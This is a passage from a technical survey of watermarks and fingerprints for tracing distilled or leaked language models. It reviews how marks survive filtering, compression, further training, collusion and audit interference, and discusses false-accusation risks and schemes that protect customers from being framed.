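Distillers usually discard poor answers. In the TextSeal experiment, Sander and colleagues filtered the traces for quality before training. Of 5,000 traces per version, 47.0 percent passed with the TextSeal mark, 48.2 percent with SynthID-Text and 48.0 percent with no mark. The filter therefore roughly halved the amount of marked text, but in an even mix of TextSeal-marked and unmarked traces it would have lowered the marked share only from 50 to 49.5 percent.

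Only 39.8 percent of the traces with the Gumbel mark passed the filter, probably because that scheme can make a text repeat itself and the filter removes repetitive traces. Sander and colleagues still found strong evidence of all three marks when they cut every training set to 1,991 traces, the number that remained for the Gumbel scheme.

If the filter treats all accounts alike, each account also keeps its share of the training text. An account with 670 replies would have about 320 left. A filter that selects for one subject could remove every reply that some accounts received.

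Chang and colleagues' test failed when unmarked text was mixed in and the marked share was a tenth or less. The unmarked traces in those trials came from the same teacher, so the students still learned the same skill.

The distiller's training method also affects how detectable the mark is. Many developers fine-tune a model by training small add-on matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. In Chang and colleagues' trials with a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detection rate rose from 16 percent with the smallest matrices to 100 percent with matrices 32 times that size. One pass through the training data gave a detection rate of 78 percent. Yang and colleagues' students had equally small matrices and one pass, yet learned the habit of asking follow-up questions. A conspicuous habit may take fewer trained weights to learn than thousands of slight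 word preferences, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or setting the smallest of them to zero (pruning). Chang and colleagues compressed the same 100 students in several ways and tested them again, with these results for a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

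| Compression | GSM8K accuracy | Students detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 95% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 70.0% | 99% |
| Pruning 10% of weights | 77.3% | 94% |
| Pruning 20% of weights | 57.6% | 82% |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 28.9% | 26% |
| 4-bit quantisation, evenly spaced values | 45.4% | 25% |
| 4-bit quantisation, NF4 format | 41.2% | 79% |

The two mildest operations left both the student and the mark almost intact. The others weakened the mark but also made the student much worse at mathematics. The 4-bit quantisation results may not apply to commercial models, because larger models often lose far less accuracy at that precision. These trials don't show whether the mark would survive in a 4-bit model that still worked well.

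### Further training on clean data

A laboratory rarely stops after one round of distillation. Chang and colleagues continued training their students on data without the watermark, either by fine-tuning on new text or by reinforcement learning. For a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, they found:

| Further training | Change in GSM8K accuracy, in points | Black-box detection | Open-weight detection |
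|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code and science | +2.4 | 6% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics in eight languages | +6.0 | 21% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on three kinds of task | −0.3 to +0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on 1,900 clean traces, as many as the student had originally learned from, reduced black-box detection to chance. This did not require knowing about the watermark or trying to remove it. With a one-token window, the older black-box test, which counts favoured tokens, still detected 39 percent of the students after the code and science training, while the gradient-based test detected 3 percent.

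The good results for reinforcement learning offer only limited reassurance, because the runs barely changed the students' weights. Fine-tuning moved them roughly 10 to 90 times as far. Commercial laboratories use far more reinforcement learning than these runs did, which could affect the mark more.

### Why the weights can keep a mark that the text has lost

Chang and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to the direction in which training moves the weights. Clean text contains no information about the secret key, so training on it does not specifically push the weights along the watermark direction. The weights can move in so many directions that two unrelated ones are almost always close to perpendicular. At most 5.3 percent of the movement during fine-tuning was along the watermark direction, and practically none was during reinforcement learning.

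Fine-tuning can still change what the student writes. A black-box test uses only that text, so it can fail to detect the mark even if the weights have hardly moved in the watermark direction. Two of the trials support this explanation. Pruning a tenth of the weights moved the student about as far along the watermark direction as fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics did, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the black-box test detected 94 percent of the pruned students and 4 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

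The high open-weight figures are weaker evidence that the watermark survived. Chang and colleagues got them by feeding the student the exact traces it was originally trained on and checking its predictions. They acknowledge that this shows the student still remembers those traces, not that the watermark survives in the weights. When they ran the same test on other prompts, detection fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

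The finding could still help a provider that has kept its replies and suspects a model whose weights are public. It would help much less if the distiller had rewritten the replies before training, and not at all against a closed chatbot.

### Habits learned from grades

The preferences that students learn from a judge's grades seem to last longer. Li and colleagues measured how much more often marked students chose the preferred alternatives than unmarked students that had received the same further training. One Llama student had learned to prefer a particular word at the start of its conclusions. On GSM8K, the difference was 43.6 percentage points at first, 39.2 after 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and 43.4 after 1,024 steps of reinforcement learning with unmarked grades.

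A larger Qwen student carried a four-part code in its choice of problem-solving strategies. Its preference for the coded strategies fell from 15.4 to 15.2 points after fine-tuning, and rose to 18.7 after reinforcement learning with a different judge. Li and colleagues suggest that general training overwrites strategies less easily than turns of phrase.

Training aimed at the code was much more effective. After 2,048 steps, one method had reduced the Qwen student's preference to 7.2 points and another to 1.8. Both methods used information about the code that an ordinary distiller would not have. Li and colleagues did not rerun their detection test on these students. The weakest marked Qwen student had originally scored 6.6 on that test, against a threshold of 1.5. If scores fell in proportion to the preference, the two methods would lower that score to about 3.1 and 0.8, so the test would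 probably still detect the first student but miss the second.

### The cost of removal

Karim and colleagues tried five known removal methods on image classifiers that had inherited a 64-bit TwinMark payload. Four made the payload undetectable in all ten students that had imitated the teacher's scores. The students' accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, from just under 60 percent.

In this experiment, the removal methods reduced accuracy just as much in classifiers that had never carried a mark. The damage therefore came from the methods, and the result doesn't show that removing the mark necessarily damages the model. A gentler method might remove it with less loss of accuracy.

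The payload in the classifier's internal features survived all five methods in every student. But none of them retrained the part of the model from which Karim and colleagues read that payload, so it did not face an equally direct attack.

A mark can remain detectable even when it can no longer identify a customer, as these payloads show. One method left the payload in the scores with about 14 of its 64 bits wrong. That is still strong evidence of the teacher, because a random payload would match that well only about 3.5 times in a million. But among 100 million customers, about 350 innocent ones would have payloads that matched at least as well. In the features, the worst average error was between six and seven bits. Even with seven wrong bits, the chance that at least one innocent customer's payload matched as well would be only about 0.4 percent.

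### Screening and altering answers during an audit

The operator of a suspect model also controls what the auditor sees. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that an operator who can distinguish test queries from normal traffic can refuse to answer them. If the test queries look like ordinary requests, the operator can't block them without turning away customers. Karim and colleagues read their feature payload from a fixed set of public pictures, and they acknowledge that an operator could evade the test by changing the model's answers to those pictures alone.

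Audits for radioactivity and for codes in grades can use ordinary mathematics and programming problems. But a sudden batch of 1,900 mathematics problems from one new account could look suspicious, as a distiller's traffic does, so shorter audits are safer. Li and colleagues separated every marked student from every reference model with about 400 queries. In one set of trials, Chang and colleagues' test detected every student from 600,000 tokens of text when the window was one or two tokens wide.

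Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal* (2025), designed a mark for an operator who actively interferes with the audit. It is for stolen weights and works as follows:

1. A registration authority creates a secret encoder, a small program that turns a passage of text into an unreadable string.
2. The owner fine-tunes the model to recover the passage from the string, together with extra symbols that allow error correction.
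3. A judge later sends encoded strings to the suspect model and measures how closely its answers match the original passages.

The scheme keeps the encoder outside the model, so a thief who inspects the weights won't find it. The judge accepts approximate matches and uses a new passage for each dispute, so thieves gain little by sharing an old one. The scheme assumes the judge and the registration authority are honest and keep the encoder secret.

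Xiong and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate on 12 models against more than ten attacks. The attacks included further fine-tuning, attempts to make the model forget a disclosed test question, and deleting or replacing words in its answers. Encoders with the wrong key never worked, even when the key was almost right. The mark lowered scores on a set of language-understanding tasks. Three of four models lost one to three percentage points, but Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 64 to 55 percent.

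Error correction helps only if the suspect model answers the encoded strings. These don't look like anything a customer would normally write, so an operator could recognise and refuse them. Like other triggers planted in a model's weights, the mark would also be unlikely to pass to a student model trained on ordinary replies.

### Survival at each stage

If each account has its own mark, a step that halves the mark's strength quadruples the text needed for an audit. For an account that supplied a hundredth of the training text, the earlier estimate of 45 million scored tokens would rise to 180 million.

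In the table, detection rates are for black-box tests at a false-positive rate of 5 percent unless stated otherwise.

| Stage | Kind of mark | Detection of the teacher | Identification of an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers | Word choice | 90–100% after mild rewriting, 5–33% after moderate | Not tested |
| Rewording prompts | Follow-up questions | Students kept 43–74% of the habit | Not tested |
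| Quality filtering | Word choice | 40–48% of marked traces kept, marks still detected with open weights | Not tested |
| Mixing with unmarked text | Word choice, three-token window | Over 90% with three-quarters marked, chance with a tenth (1% false positives) | Not tested |
| 8-bit quantisation or 10% pruning | Word choice | Fell by at most 3 points | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Word choice | 100% | Not tested |
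| Fine-tuning on clean text | Word choice | 3–33%, or 92–100% with open weights and the original training traces | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on clean text | Preferences learned from grades | Preference fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points (wording) and from 15.4 to 15.2 (strategies) | Not tested |
| Deliberate removal | Payload in an image classifier's scores | Undetectable after four of five methods | Too many wrong bits after the fifth |
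| Deliberate removal | Payload in an image classifier's features | All students detected | Possible if one customer received all the training answers |
| Altering answers during the audit | *iSeal*, in stolen weights | 100% success | Not tested |

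## Fingerprinting each copy of the weights

Each weight in a model has the same function in every copy, so the positions of a codeword line up across copies, as they do in film screeners but not in a chatbot's replies. This restores the marking assumption, at least roughly.

Colluders can compare two copies by subtracting one file's weights from the other's. This cancels out the shared model and any part of the mark that both copies contain. They can also average the corresponding weights of all their copies without studying the differences. Because the copies started from the same model, the average usually works as well as any of them and takes no more compute to run.

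### What averaging does to a mark

Engineers had already studied this attack on images and sound. Trappe, Wu and Liu, in *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, treat each user's copy as the original plus that user's mark. The marks are at right angles to one another, so a test for one user's mark gives zero on another's. If K users average their copies in equal shares, the test score for each of their marks falls to 1/K, and the mark's energy falls to 1/K². Equal shares are the fairest choice for the colluders because each runs the same risk of detection.

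An innocent user's mark also becomes harder to rule out as more users collude. If every mark has length 1, the average of K colluders' marks lies √((K − 1)/K) from each colluder's mark and √((K + 1)/K) from everyone else's. With two colluders, those distances are 0.71 and 1.22. With 100, they are 0.995 and 1.005, so a little noise can hide the difference.

*A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* (Ergun, Kilian and Kumar, 1999) proves that a large enough coalition defeats every scheme of this kind. It represents a document as n numbers that the owner can change slightly. The colluders average their copies and add a little random noise to each number. If an outsider replaces one colluder, the average changes so little that the noise hides the difference. A tracer that would have named the original colluder will therefore sometimes still name that person after the swap, when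 they are innocent.

The attack takes on the order of √(n/ln n) copies. That is close to the fewest possible, because *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks* (Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues, 1998) had shown that erasing normally distributed marks takes on the order of √(n/ln m) copies when the owner has distributed m of them. Ignoring the constants, a million usable values would resist about 270 colluders and a billion about 7,000. A large model has far more than a billion weights, but n counts only the values in which the owner can hide a mark independently. The n needed to resist c colluders grows roughly as c², as does the length of Tardos's code.

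### The first codes for weights

*DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) put a collusion-resistant code into a neural network's weights. The owner fine-tunes each user's copy with an extra training goal that adjusts one layer's weights until a secret calculation on them gives that user's fingerprint. *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia* (2003) introduced this type of code for images. Keeping a 1 only where every colluder's code has a 1 gives a different pattern for each coalition up to a certain size.

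Chen and colleagues give an example with seven users, in which users 6 and 7 average their copies:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, counting a 0 as −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pattern the owner reads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No other coalition leaves 1s in exactly the first two positions, so the owner can name both users.

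The main experiments involved 31 users and two small image classifiers. For coalitions of up to five users, the owner identified every member and accused nobody else. When three users averaged copies that carried ordinary watermarks instead, the owner identified the right group only 3.84 percent of the time. The averaged model was as accurate as the original.

This code depends on distinguishing positions where all the colluders' copies agree from positions where almost all of them do. With five colluders, one differing copy lowers the average at a position from 1 to 0.6, which is easy to detect, but with 100 it lowers the average only to 0.98. The method also takes a lot of computation for a large model, because every copy needs its own round of fine-tuning. For the two classifiers, that took 2.6 and 5.2 percent of the original training time.

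Reading a DeepMarks fingerprint requires the weights, which a pirate may keep on a private server. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, tried to identify a colluder through queries before examining the weights. They trained 100 copies of a small digit classifier to give planted answers to the same 1,000 trigger images. A ten-symbol version of Tardos's code determined which digit each copy gave for each image. The owner shows the images to a suspect model one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Identifying a lone leaker took 18 queries on average, compared with about 600 if every user had separate triggers.

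The experiments also measured how well the marking assumption holds for a neural network. When six users averaged their copies, the merged model broke the assumption on 5.6 percent of the triggers. The figure rose to 15.6 percent after fine-tuning and 29.0 percent after heavy pruning. The owner still found a colluder in every trial, but needed more queries. Each copy also had a second mark in its weights, which the owner could use to find the rest of the coalition after obtaining the file.

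*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2024) applies the scheme to federated learning, where many data owners train one model together without sharing their data. The marks in the weights survived almost intact, but the planted answers could no longer identify anyone until the researchers changed the training so that the answers depended on more of the network.

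### Thousands of planted answers in a language model

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to plant many more answers in a language model. The owner gives the model the opening of an ordinary English sentence, sets aside the most likely next tokens, which together make up 80 percent of the probability, and picks one of the three next most likely at random. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give that token. The answer is unusual but sensible, so learning it disturbs the model much less than learning a random word would. The researchers planted 24,576 of these answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a significant loss of quality. When they planted 8,192, over 60 percent survived fine-tuning on other data.

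If every copy had its own set of question-answer pairs, colluders could run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues therefore let copies share pairs. The owner puts each pair into each copy independently with probability p, so some pairs end up in every colluder's copy. To trace a model, the owner asks it all the questions. Each planted answer it gives adds a point to every copy that contains that pair, and the owner suspects the copy with the most points.

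The tests used three colluders among 2,048 copies, with p = 0.243. With 2,048 pairs in total, each copy contains about 500, and all three colluders share about 29. If the colluders suppress every other pair, each still scores about 29, while an innocent copy scores about 7 on average. Detection in the tests was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 pairs.

The guarantee assumes that the coalition gives an answer whenever all its copies agree on it. This is the marking assumption again. Under it, the number of pairs needed to catch at least one of K colluders among N copies, with failure probability δ, is at most of the order of

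M = 2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ).

The bound grows slowly with the number of copies but much faster with the number of colluders. Going from three colluders to ten multiplies it by about 160 billion, whereas Tardos's code would become 11 times longer. This is because only pairs shared by the whole coalition are certain to survive, and at a fixed p each new member reduces their number by the same factor.

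Nasery and colleagues reply that large coalitions are uneconomical because running K models makes every answer K times as expensive. This is true when colluders run their copies side by side, but not when they average the weights into a single model. The researchers' tracing rule also always returns the copy with the highest score, so it may return an innocent recipient's copy if the coalition is larger than planned.

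### A codeword built from modules

*DeepMarks* and *Scalable Fingerprinting* require the owner to fine-tune each copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) removes that step with a method called PPMoE, which works on mixture-of-experts models. In this common design, many layers contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for any one token.

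PPMoE writes the codeword into the router's choices:

1. The owner sets the code's size. By default, a codeword has 16 positions with four possible symbols at each, which gives 64 combinations of position and symbol.
2. Each position gets a secret trigger, such as an invented word or a rare string of punctuation. Each combination gets a designated expert that the model seldom uses.
3. For each combination, the owner trains a small module, a set of changes to the attention weights that come before the router. If a prompt begins with that position's trigger, the module steers the last token of the prompt to the designated expert. On ordinary prompts it should have almost no effect.
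4. For each new licensee, the owner draws a random codeword in the style of Tardos, with different secret probabilities for the symbols at each position.
5. The owner adds the 16 modules that match the codeword to the base model's weights and sends out the result.

The 64 modules allow 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different codewords. Training them took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model and 2.1 hours for a larger one. Making a licensee's copy then took 0.6 and 3.2 seconds, respectively, on a desktop computer. The modules have to be trained together because 16 of them in one model can interfere with each other. When Liu and colleagues trained them separately, they could recover the full codeword from only 25 of 50 copies.

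The owner can read the codeword in three ways. One is to run prompts with each trigger through the suspect model's weights and see which designated expert the router selects. Another is to subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculate what fraction of each module the difference contains. In an intact copy, this fraction was at least 0.9998 for modules that were present and about 0.0001 for the others.

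The third way needs only the suspect model's answers. The owner builds candidate models with different codewords and checks which one gives those answers the highest probability, changing one symbol of the codeword at a time until the match stops improving. A final comparison with the unmarked base model is meant to keep the owner from finding a codeword where there is none.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters:

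| Access to the suspect model | Queries per copy | Symbols read correctly | Complete codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by either method | – | 100% | all |
| Answers with token probabilities | 256 | at least 99.6% | 239 of 240 |
| Text alone | 128 | at least 98.8% | 234 of 240 |

With the weights, they also correctly identified all 10,000 licensees. None of the unmarked base models produced a false match.

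The weight reading was the hardest to disrupt. After removing the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, the owner could read only 69 to 77 percent of the symbols from the routing, but still all of them from the weights. Fine-tuning hardly affected the mark, although the test lasted only 300 steps with two examples each, far less training than a commercial developer would do.

The copies kept 96.9 percent of the base models' accuracy on average, and Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible. Some models lost much more on individual tests. One DeepSeek model fell from 45.7 to 38.3 percent on a reading test, and Moonshot's Moonlight fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent on programming, drops that a company selling a frontier model would notice.

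An operator can also easily filter out PPMoE's triggers, which is why Nasery and colleagues used ordinary sentences as triggers. Reading the fingerprint directly from the weights requires no triggers, but the owner must first obtain the weight file.

### The coalitions that PPMoE survives

The collusion tests used averaged weights and gave the owner access to the averaged file. In each cell below, the first number is the largest coalition for which the owner found every member in every trial, and the second is the largest for which the owner always found at least one:

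| Symbols and positions | Modules | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 32 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 and 16 (default) | 64 | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 4 and 32 | 128 | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 and 8 | 128 | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 and 12 | 192 | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

Liu and colleagues highlight that the owner could identify a colluder in coalitions of up to 100. That test had only 100 licensees, so the largest coalition included every licensee and left nobody innocent to accuse. In the more informative test, with 10,000 licensees, the default code handled five colluders but not eight, the next size tested.

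Five colluders is a lot for a code as short as PPMoE's, which has 16 positions that carry two bits each. A Tardos code for five colluders among 10,000 users, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, has about 9,600 binary positions under Laarhoven and de Weger's proof. PPMoE's code can be so much shorter because averaged weights, unlike a pirated film, show what share of the coalition had each symbol. If two of five colluders have a module, the average contains 0.4 of it, and the owner can calculate that share directly from the weights file instead of estimating it from the model's text output.

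The shares don't always show who took part. For example, if codewords had only two positions, two licensees with 02 and 13 would produce the same average as two others with 03 and 12. If all four are customers, the owner can't tell which pair colluded and has to abstain.

Such coincidences become more common as the number of licensees grows. Five colluders can produce 56 different sets of shares at a position with four symbols, so 16 positions allow about 10²⁸ results, far more than the 8 × 10¹⁷ possible coalitions of five among 10,000 licensees. The possible coalitions of 15 outnumber the results they could produce, so no method of reading the default code could tell them all apart. The tests failed well before that limit, probably because random codewords don't spread the coalitions evenly over the results.

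Unlike Tardos's proof, these tests cover only averaging. Colluders could take each layer from a different copy, or average the copies and then fine-tune the result. They could also add noise, as in the attack by Ergun and colleagues. The noise would blur the shares, but it might take a lot. Liu and colleagues could still read every symbol from the weights after reducing the attention weights of single copies to 4-bit precision.

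Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, try to make averaged copies useless instead of tracing the people who average them. They found that averaging fingerprinted image generators still gives good pictures, but the fingerprint disappears or points to somebody uninvolved. Their defence reorders, rescales and changes the signs of some weights differently in each copy. These changes cancel out within a single copy, so its pictures stay the same. When two copies were averaged, the changes no longer cancelled out, and a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones rose from 23 to 79. Colluders might get around this by aligning their copies' weights before averaging them. Liu and colleagues use a similar procedure to read a mark after someone has rearranged a model's weights, although they have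 the original for comparison.

PPMoE's threat model also leaves out large-scale distillation, the kind of copying that matters most to providers of closed models. Liu and colleagues assume that an adversary can't afford it, because it would cost about as much as developing a model honestly. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 suggest that some companies find it worthwhile. A licensee could distil a fingerprinted copy in private, and the student would be unlikely to inherit the codeword because the modules are nearly inactive without their triggers.

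### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Weight fingerprints are meant for this situation, where a known list of recipients all receive the same model. A separate codeword in each copy could have shown whose copy leaked, though not necessarily who uploaded it. At PPMoE's slower rate of 3.2 seconds per copy, making 10,000 copies would take about nine hours. PPMoE would not have worked on LLaMA, which was not a mixture-of-experts model, but the planted answers of Nasery and colleagues do work on LLaMA's successors.

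The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, but little is publicly known about it. When Mensch confirmed the leak, he did not explain how the watermark worked, whether each customer had a different one, or whether Mistral had used it to find the source. Mistral could have learned that the file came from an early-access customer from a mark unique to each customer, a confession, or the customer's own investigation. The case therefore can't count as a successful trace by fingerprint.

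If PPMoE's results carry over to other models, a codeword in the weights would normally have survived the quantisation of the leaked file.

### A model that stays on the provider's servers

If a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra leaked, a fingerprint in the weights could distinguish only between copies of the model, such as those in the provider's own data centres, those at cloud companies that host it, and those used internally for research or testing. It could not identify an account that had only sent queries.

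There would be few holders, which suits the codes well. With 100 marked copies, PPMoE's default code identified every member of coalitions of up to 20. A thief who stole copies from several data centres and averaged their weights would probably still leave a traceable fingerprint.

The codeword would identify the leaked copy but not the person who leaked it. If 30 engineers can read the same file, a match narrows the search to those 30 and anyone who broke into the machine. The provider would need access logs to narrow it further. Giving each team its own copy would also help, but staff would have to track more files and test each one, since the modules can affect accuracy.

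Some copies would have no codeword. In PPMoE, the owner trains the modules after finishing the base model, so neither the base model nor the files saved while training it carry a mark. Liu and colleagues assume that the base model, from which the owner makes the marked copies, stays secret. A thief who took it would have an untraceable copy and could also subtract it from any marked copy to isolate that copy's fingerprint.

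## Accusing an account: error rates, framing and proof

A provider that finds traces of an account's mark in a suspect model has to decide whether they justify naming the customer. That depends partly on how many accounts it tested, because a score that would be striking if it had tested only one account is bound to turn up by chance among 100 million.

### Testing every account

If a provider tests a suspect model for the marks of 100 million accounts, and the test wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent accounts, it will flag about 100,000 of them. Even if the test also flags all 24,000 accounts that a distiller used, about four out of five flagged accounts will be innocent.

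To keep the chance of flagging anyone innocent below one in a thousand, the provider must divide that figure among all the accounts, which allows an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ for each. Collusion-secure codes have this correction built in, since the formula for their length includes the number of users. A provider that tests accounts one by one has to make the correction itself. The provider will probably also audit more than one model. If it checked 20 rival models every month for a year, with a one-in-a-thousand risk each time, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 21 percent.

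*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) describes how the same error affects tests that detect a watermark and identify the user at the same time. Such a test scores a text under every user's key and treats the text as marked if the highest score passes a threshold. In the earlier example of the Gumbel scheme, a marked 200-token passage scores about 300 under the right key, while an unmarked one scores about 200 under a given key. But the highest of 100 million scores for unmarked text would be about 290, so the provider could hardly tell marked text from unmarked text.

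Their remedy is to use some tokens for a mark that all users share and the rest for the user's identity. The provider uses only the shared tokens to decide whether the text is marked, before trying to identify the user. Auditing a distilled model in the same order would protect all the provider's customers from false accusation if the model had never learned from the provider's text, but it would not protect innocent customers if the model had learned from somebody else's account.

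A provider can also reduce the risk of accusing an innocent customer by drawing account numbers at random from a range much larger than the number of accounts. According to Janas and colleagues, one earlier scheme recovered a 16-bit message from a short text about 74 percent of the time and a 24-bit message only about 30 percent. If nearly every possible number belongs to somebody, most misreadings will name an innocent customer. With 100 million accounts and 37-bit numbers, fewer than one possible number in a thousand is in use, so a misread number will almost always belong to nobody. Numbering the accounts alone would take 27 bits, so this adds ten.

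### The limit of a ranking test

The decoy-key test of Chang and colleagues can't reach an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ in practice, because it would need about 10¹¹ decoys. With M decoys, its p-value can't fall below 1/(M + 1), the chance that an innocent key ranks first.

The table applies this to a provider that tests every account and to one that tests only 300 groups of accounts that already looked suspicious in its logs. The computing times are again based on 450 processor hours for 1,000 keys.

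| Tested | Error rate per test | Innocent ones flagged, on average | Decoys needed | Processor hours to prepare the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million accounts | 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 999 | 45 million |
| 100 million accounts | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 | 100 billion | 45 billion |
| 300 groups | 10⁻³ | 0.3 | 999 | 600 |
| 300 groups | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 300,000 | 135,000 |

A provider can use fewer decoys by fitting a bell curve to their scores and calculating how far out the real key lies, but 999 decoys are enough to check the curve's shape only to about three standard deviations. An error rate of 10⁻¹¹ corresponds to 6.7. Tests that calculate a p-value from a formula are not limited by the number of decoys, but their assumptions are just as hard to check at such small error rates. For example, a test that counts repeated text as new evidence can produce a tiny p-value for an innocent model.

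The provider could get around the limit more soundly by giving each account several keys, each used after different preceding words. It could then run a separate ranking for each key, with fresh decoys every time. About 100,000 innocent accounts would come first in the first ranking, and about 100 of those would come first again in the second. After four rankings, the expected number of innocent accounts left would be 0.0001. However, each ranking would use only a quarter of the evidence, and a guilty account would have to come first in all four.

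Some keys give more false alarms than others, so a customer whose account kept such a key for years could repeatedly come under suspicion in audits.

### Starting from a list of suspects

If the provider tests 300 suspected groups with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per group, it has about a 26 percent chance of flagging at least one innocent group. If three of the groups supplied training text and the test finds all three, correct matches will outnumber false ones by ten to one on average.

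The shorter list also lowers the evidence needed for each match from 6.7 standard deviations to about 4.5. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the training text carried a green-list mark, the audit then needs about 200,000 scored tokens instead of 450,000.

The provider must choose its list of suspects before it looks at any scores. If it tests all 100 million accounts and then lists the 300 with the highest scores, it has still run 100 million tests. Choosing suspects from the logs does not cause this problem if the marks were random, because an innocent group's mark is then unrelated to whatever made its traffic look suspicious.

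### Correct matches that point to innocent customers

A lower error rate does not protect customers whose text entered the training data without their involvement. A company may publish a model's answers on its website, where a rival's crawler collects them. A proxy service may resell its users' transcripts, or a thief may send requests with a stolen API key. Somebody might imitate an account's mark in text that the account never received. In any of these cases, the match could have a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ and still lead to someone who did nothing wrong.

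*Anonymous Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 1997) points out that a real trial would have to consider whether someone could have stolen the copy from an honest buyer.

A strong match suggests that the developer used a lot of the account's text, not just a few published replies, which would rarely leave a detectable trace in a large training set. But a thief with a stolen key can also generate a lot of text, in which case the logs may show a sudden change in the account's volume, subjects or IP addresses. Even a correct match identifies only the account whose text the developer used, not who trained the model.

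### How a provider could frame a customer

Customers may also have reason to distrust the provider. In an ordinary fingerprinting scheme, the provider knows every codeword and can produce text that carries any of them. Pfitzmann and Waidner conclude that a merchant in this position can't convince a third party of a customer's guilt, because the merchant could have made up everything in the pirated copy.

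Charpentier and colleagues found that a provider using Tardos's code can frame a customer by lying about the secret biases, the probabilities it used to draw a 1 at each position in the codewords. The provider doesn't need to forge anything in the copy or change the customer's codeword.

In one example, three colluders make a copy with a 1,000-position code by taking each symbol at random from one of their own copies. An innocent customer's codeword agrees with the copy at about three-quarters of the positions. These agreements normally add few points because most involve common symbols. But if the provider replaces the bias at a position with a new random one, the shared symbol may appear rare. An agreement at that position then adds 2.16 points on average, and a disagreement subtracts the same amount. Since agreements are three times as common, each replacement raises the customer's score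 by about 1.08 points. After about 200 replacements, the customer reaches 212 points, the colluders' original average. In a simulation, the scores of ten innocent customers passed the colluders' scores after 20 to 30 percent of the biases had changed.

A judge who looked at the new biases would see nothing wrong, because they follow the same distribution as the old ones. The judge could ask for the whole table of codewords, but the provider could redraw the other customers' symbols to fit the false biases. To expose the fraud, the judge would have to get a copy from an uninvolved customer and compare it with the table.

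### Codewords that the provider does not know

Asymmetric fingerprinting prevents framing by hiding each customer's full codeword from the provider. Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues (2015) explain in *Communication optimal tardos-based asymmetric fingerprinting* that the provider should always be able to prove to a judge that at least one member of a coalition of limited size took part, but should not be able to incriminate anyone innocent.

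In earlier asymmetric schemes, customers generated their own codewords. This doesn't work with Tardos's code, because the symbols have to follow biases that customers must not know. Charpentier and colleagues solved the problem with a protocol similar to drawing cards from a face-down pack:

1. For each position, the provider encrypts a pack of cards, each with a 1 or a 0 on it. The share of 1s in the pack equals the bias. The provider publishes the encrypted packs in a directory that nobody can alter afterwards.
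2. The customer receives a shuffled list of encrypted keys to the cards, picks one and adds a second layer of encryption. The provider removes its own layer without learning which key the customer picked. The customer then removes the other layer and opens one card, which gives the symbol for that position.
3. The customer reveals about half of the symbols to the provider. The provider chooses the same positions for every customer, and customers do not learn which ones they are.
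4. The provider embeds the codeword while it is still encrypted, so only the customer sees the finished copy.
5. If a pirated copy appears, the provider scores every customer on the half it knows and sends a list of suspects to a judge. The judge checks those scores, obtains the keys to the cards from the provider and the suspects, and scores the full codewords.

The published packs fix the biases, so the provider can't change them later. It also can't forge a convincing copy, because it doesn't know half of the customer's codeword. A judge who distrusts the provider can rely on that half alone.

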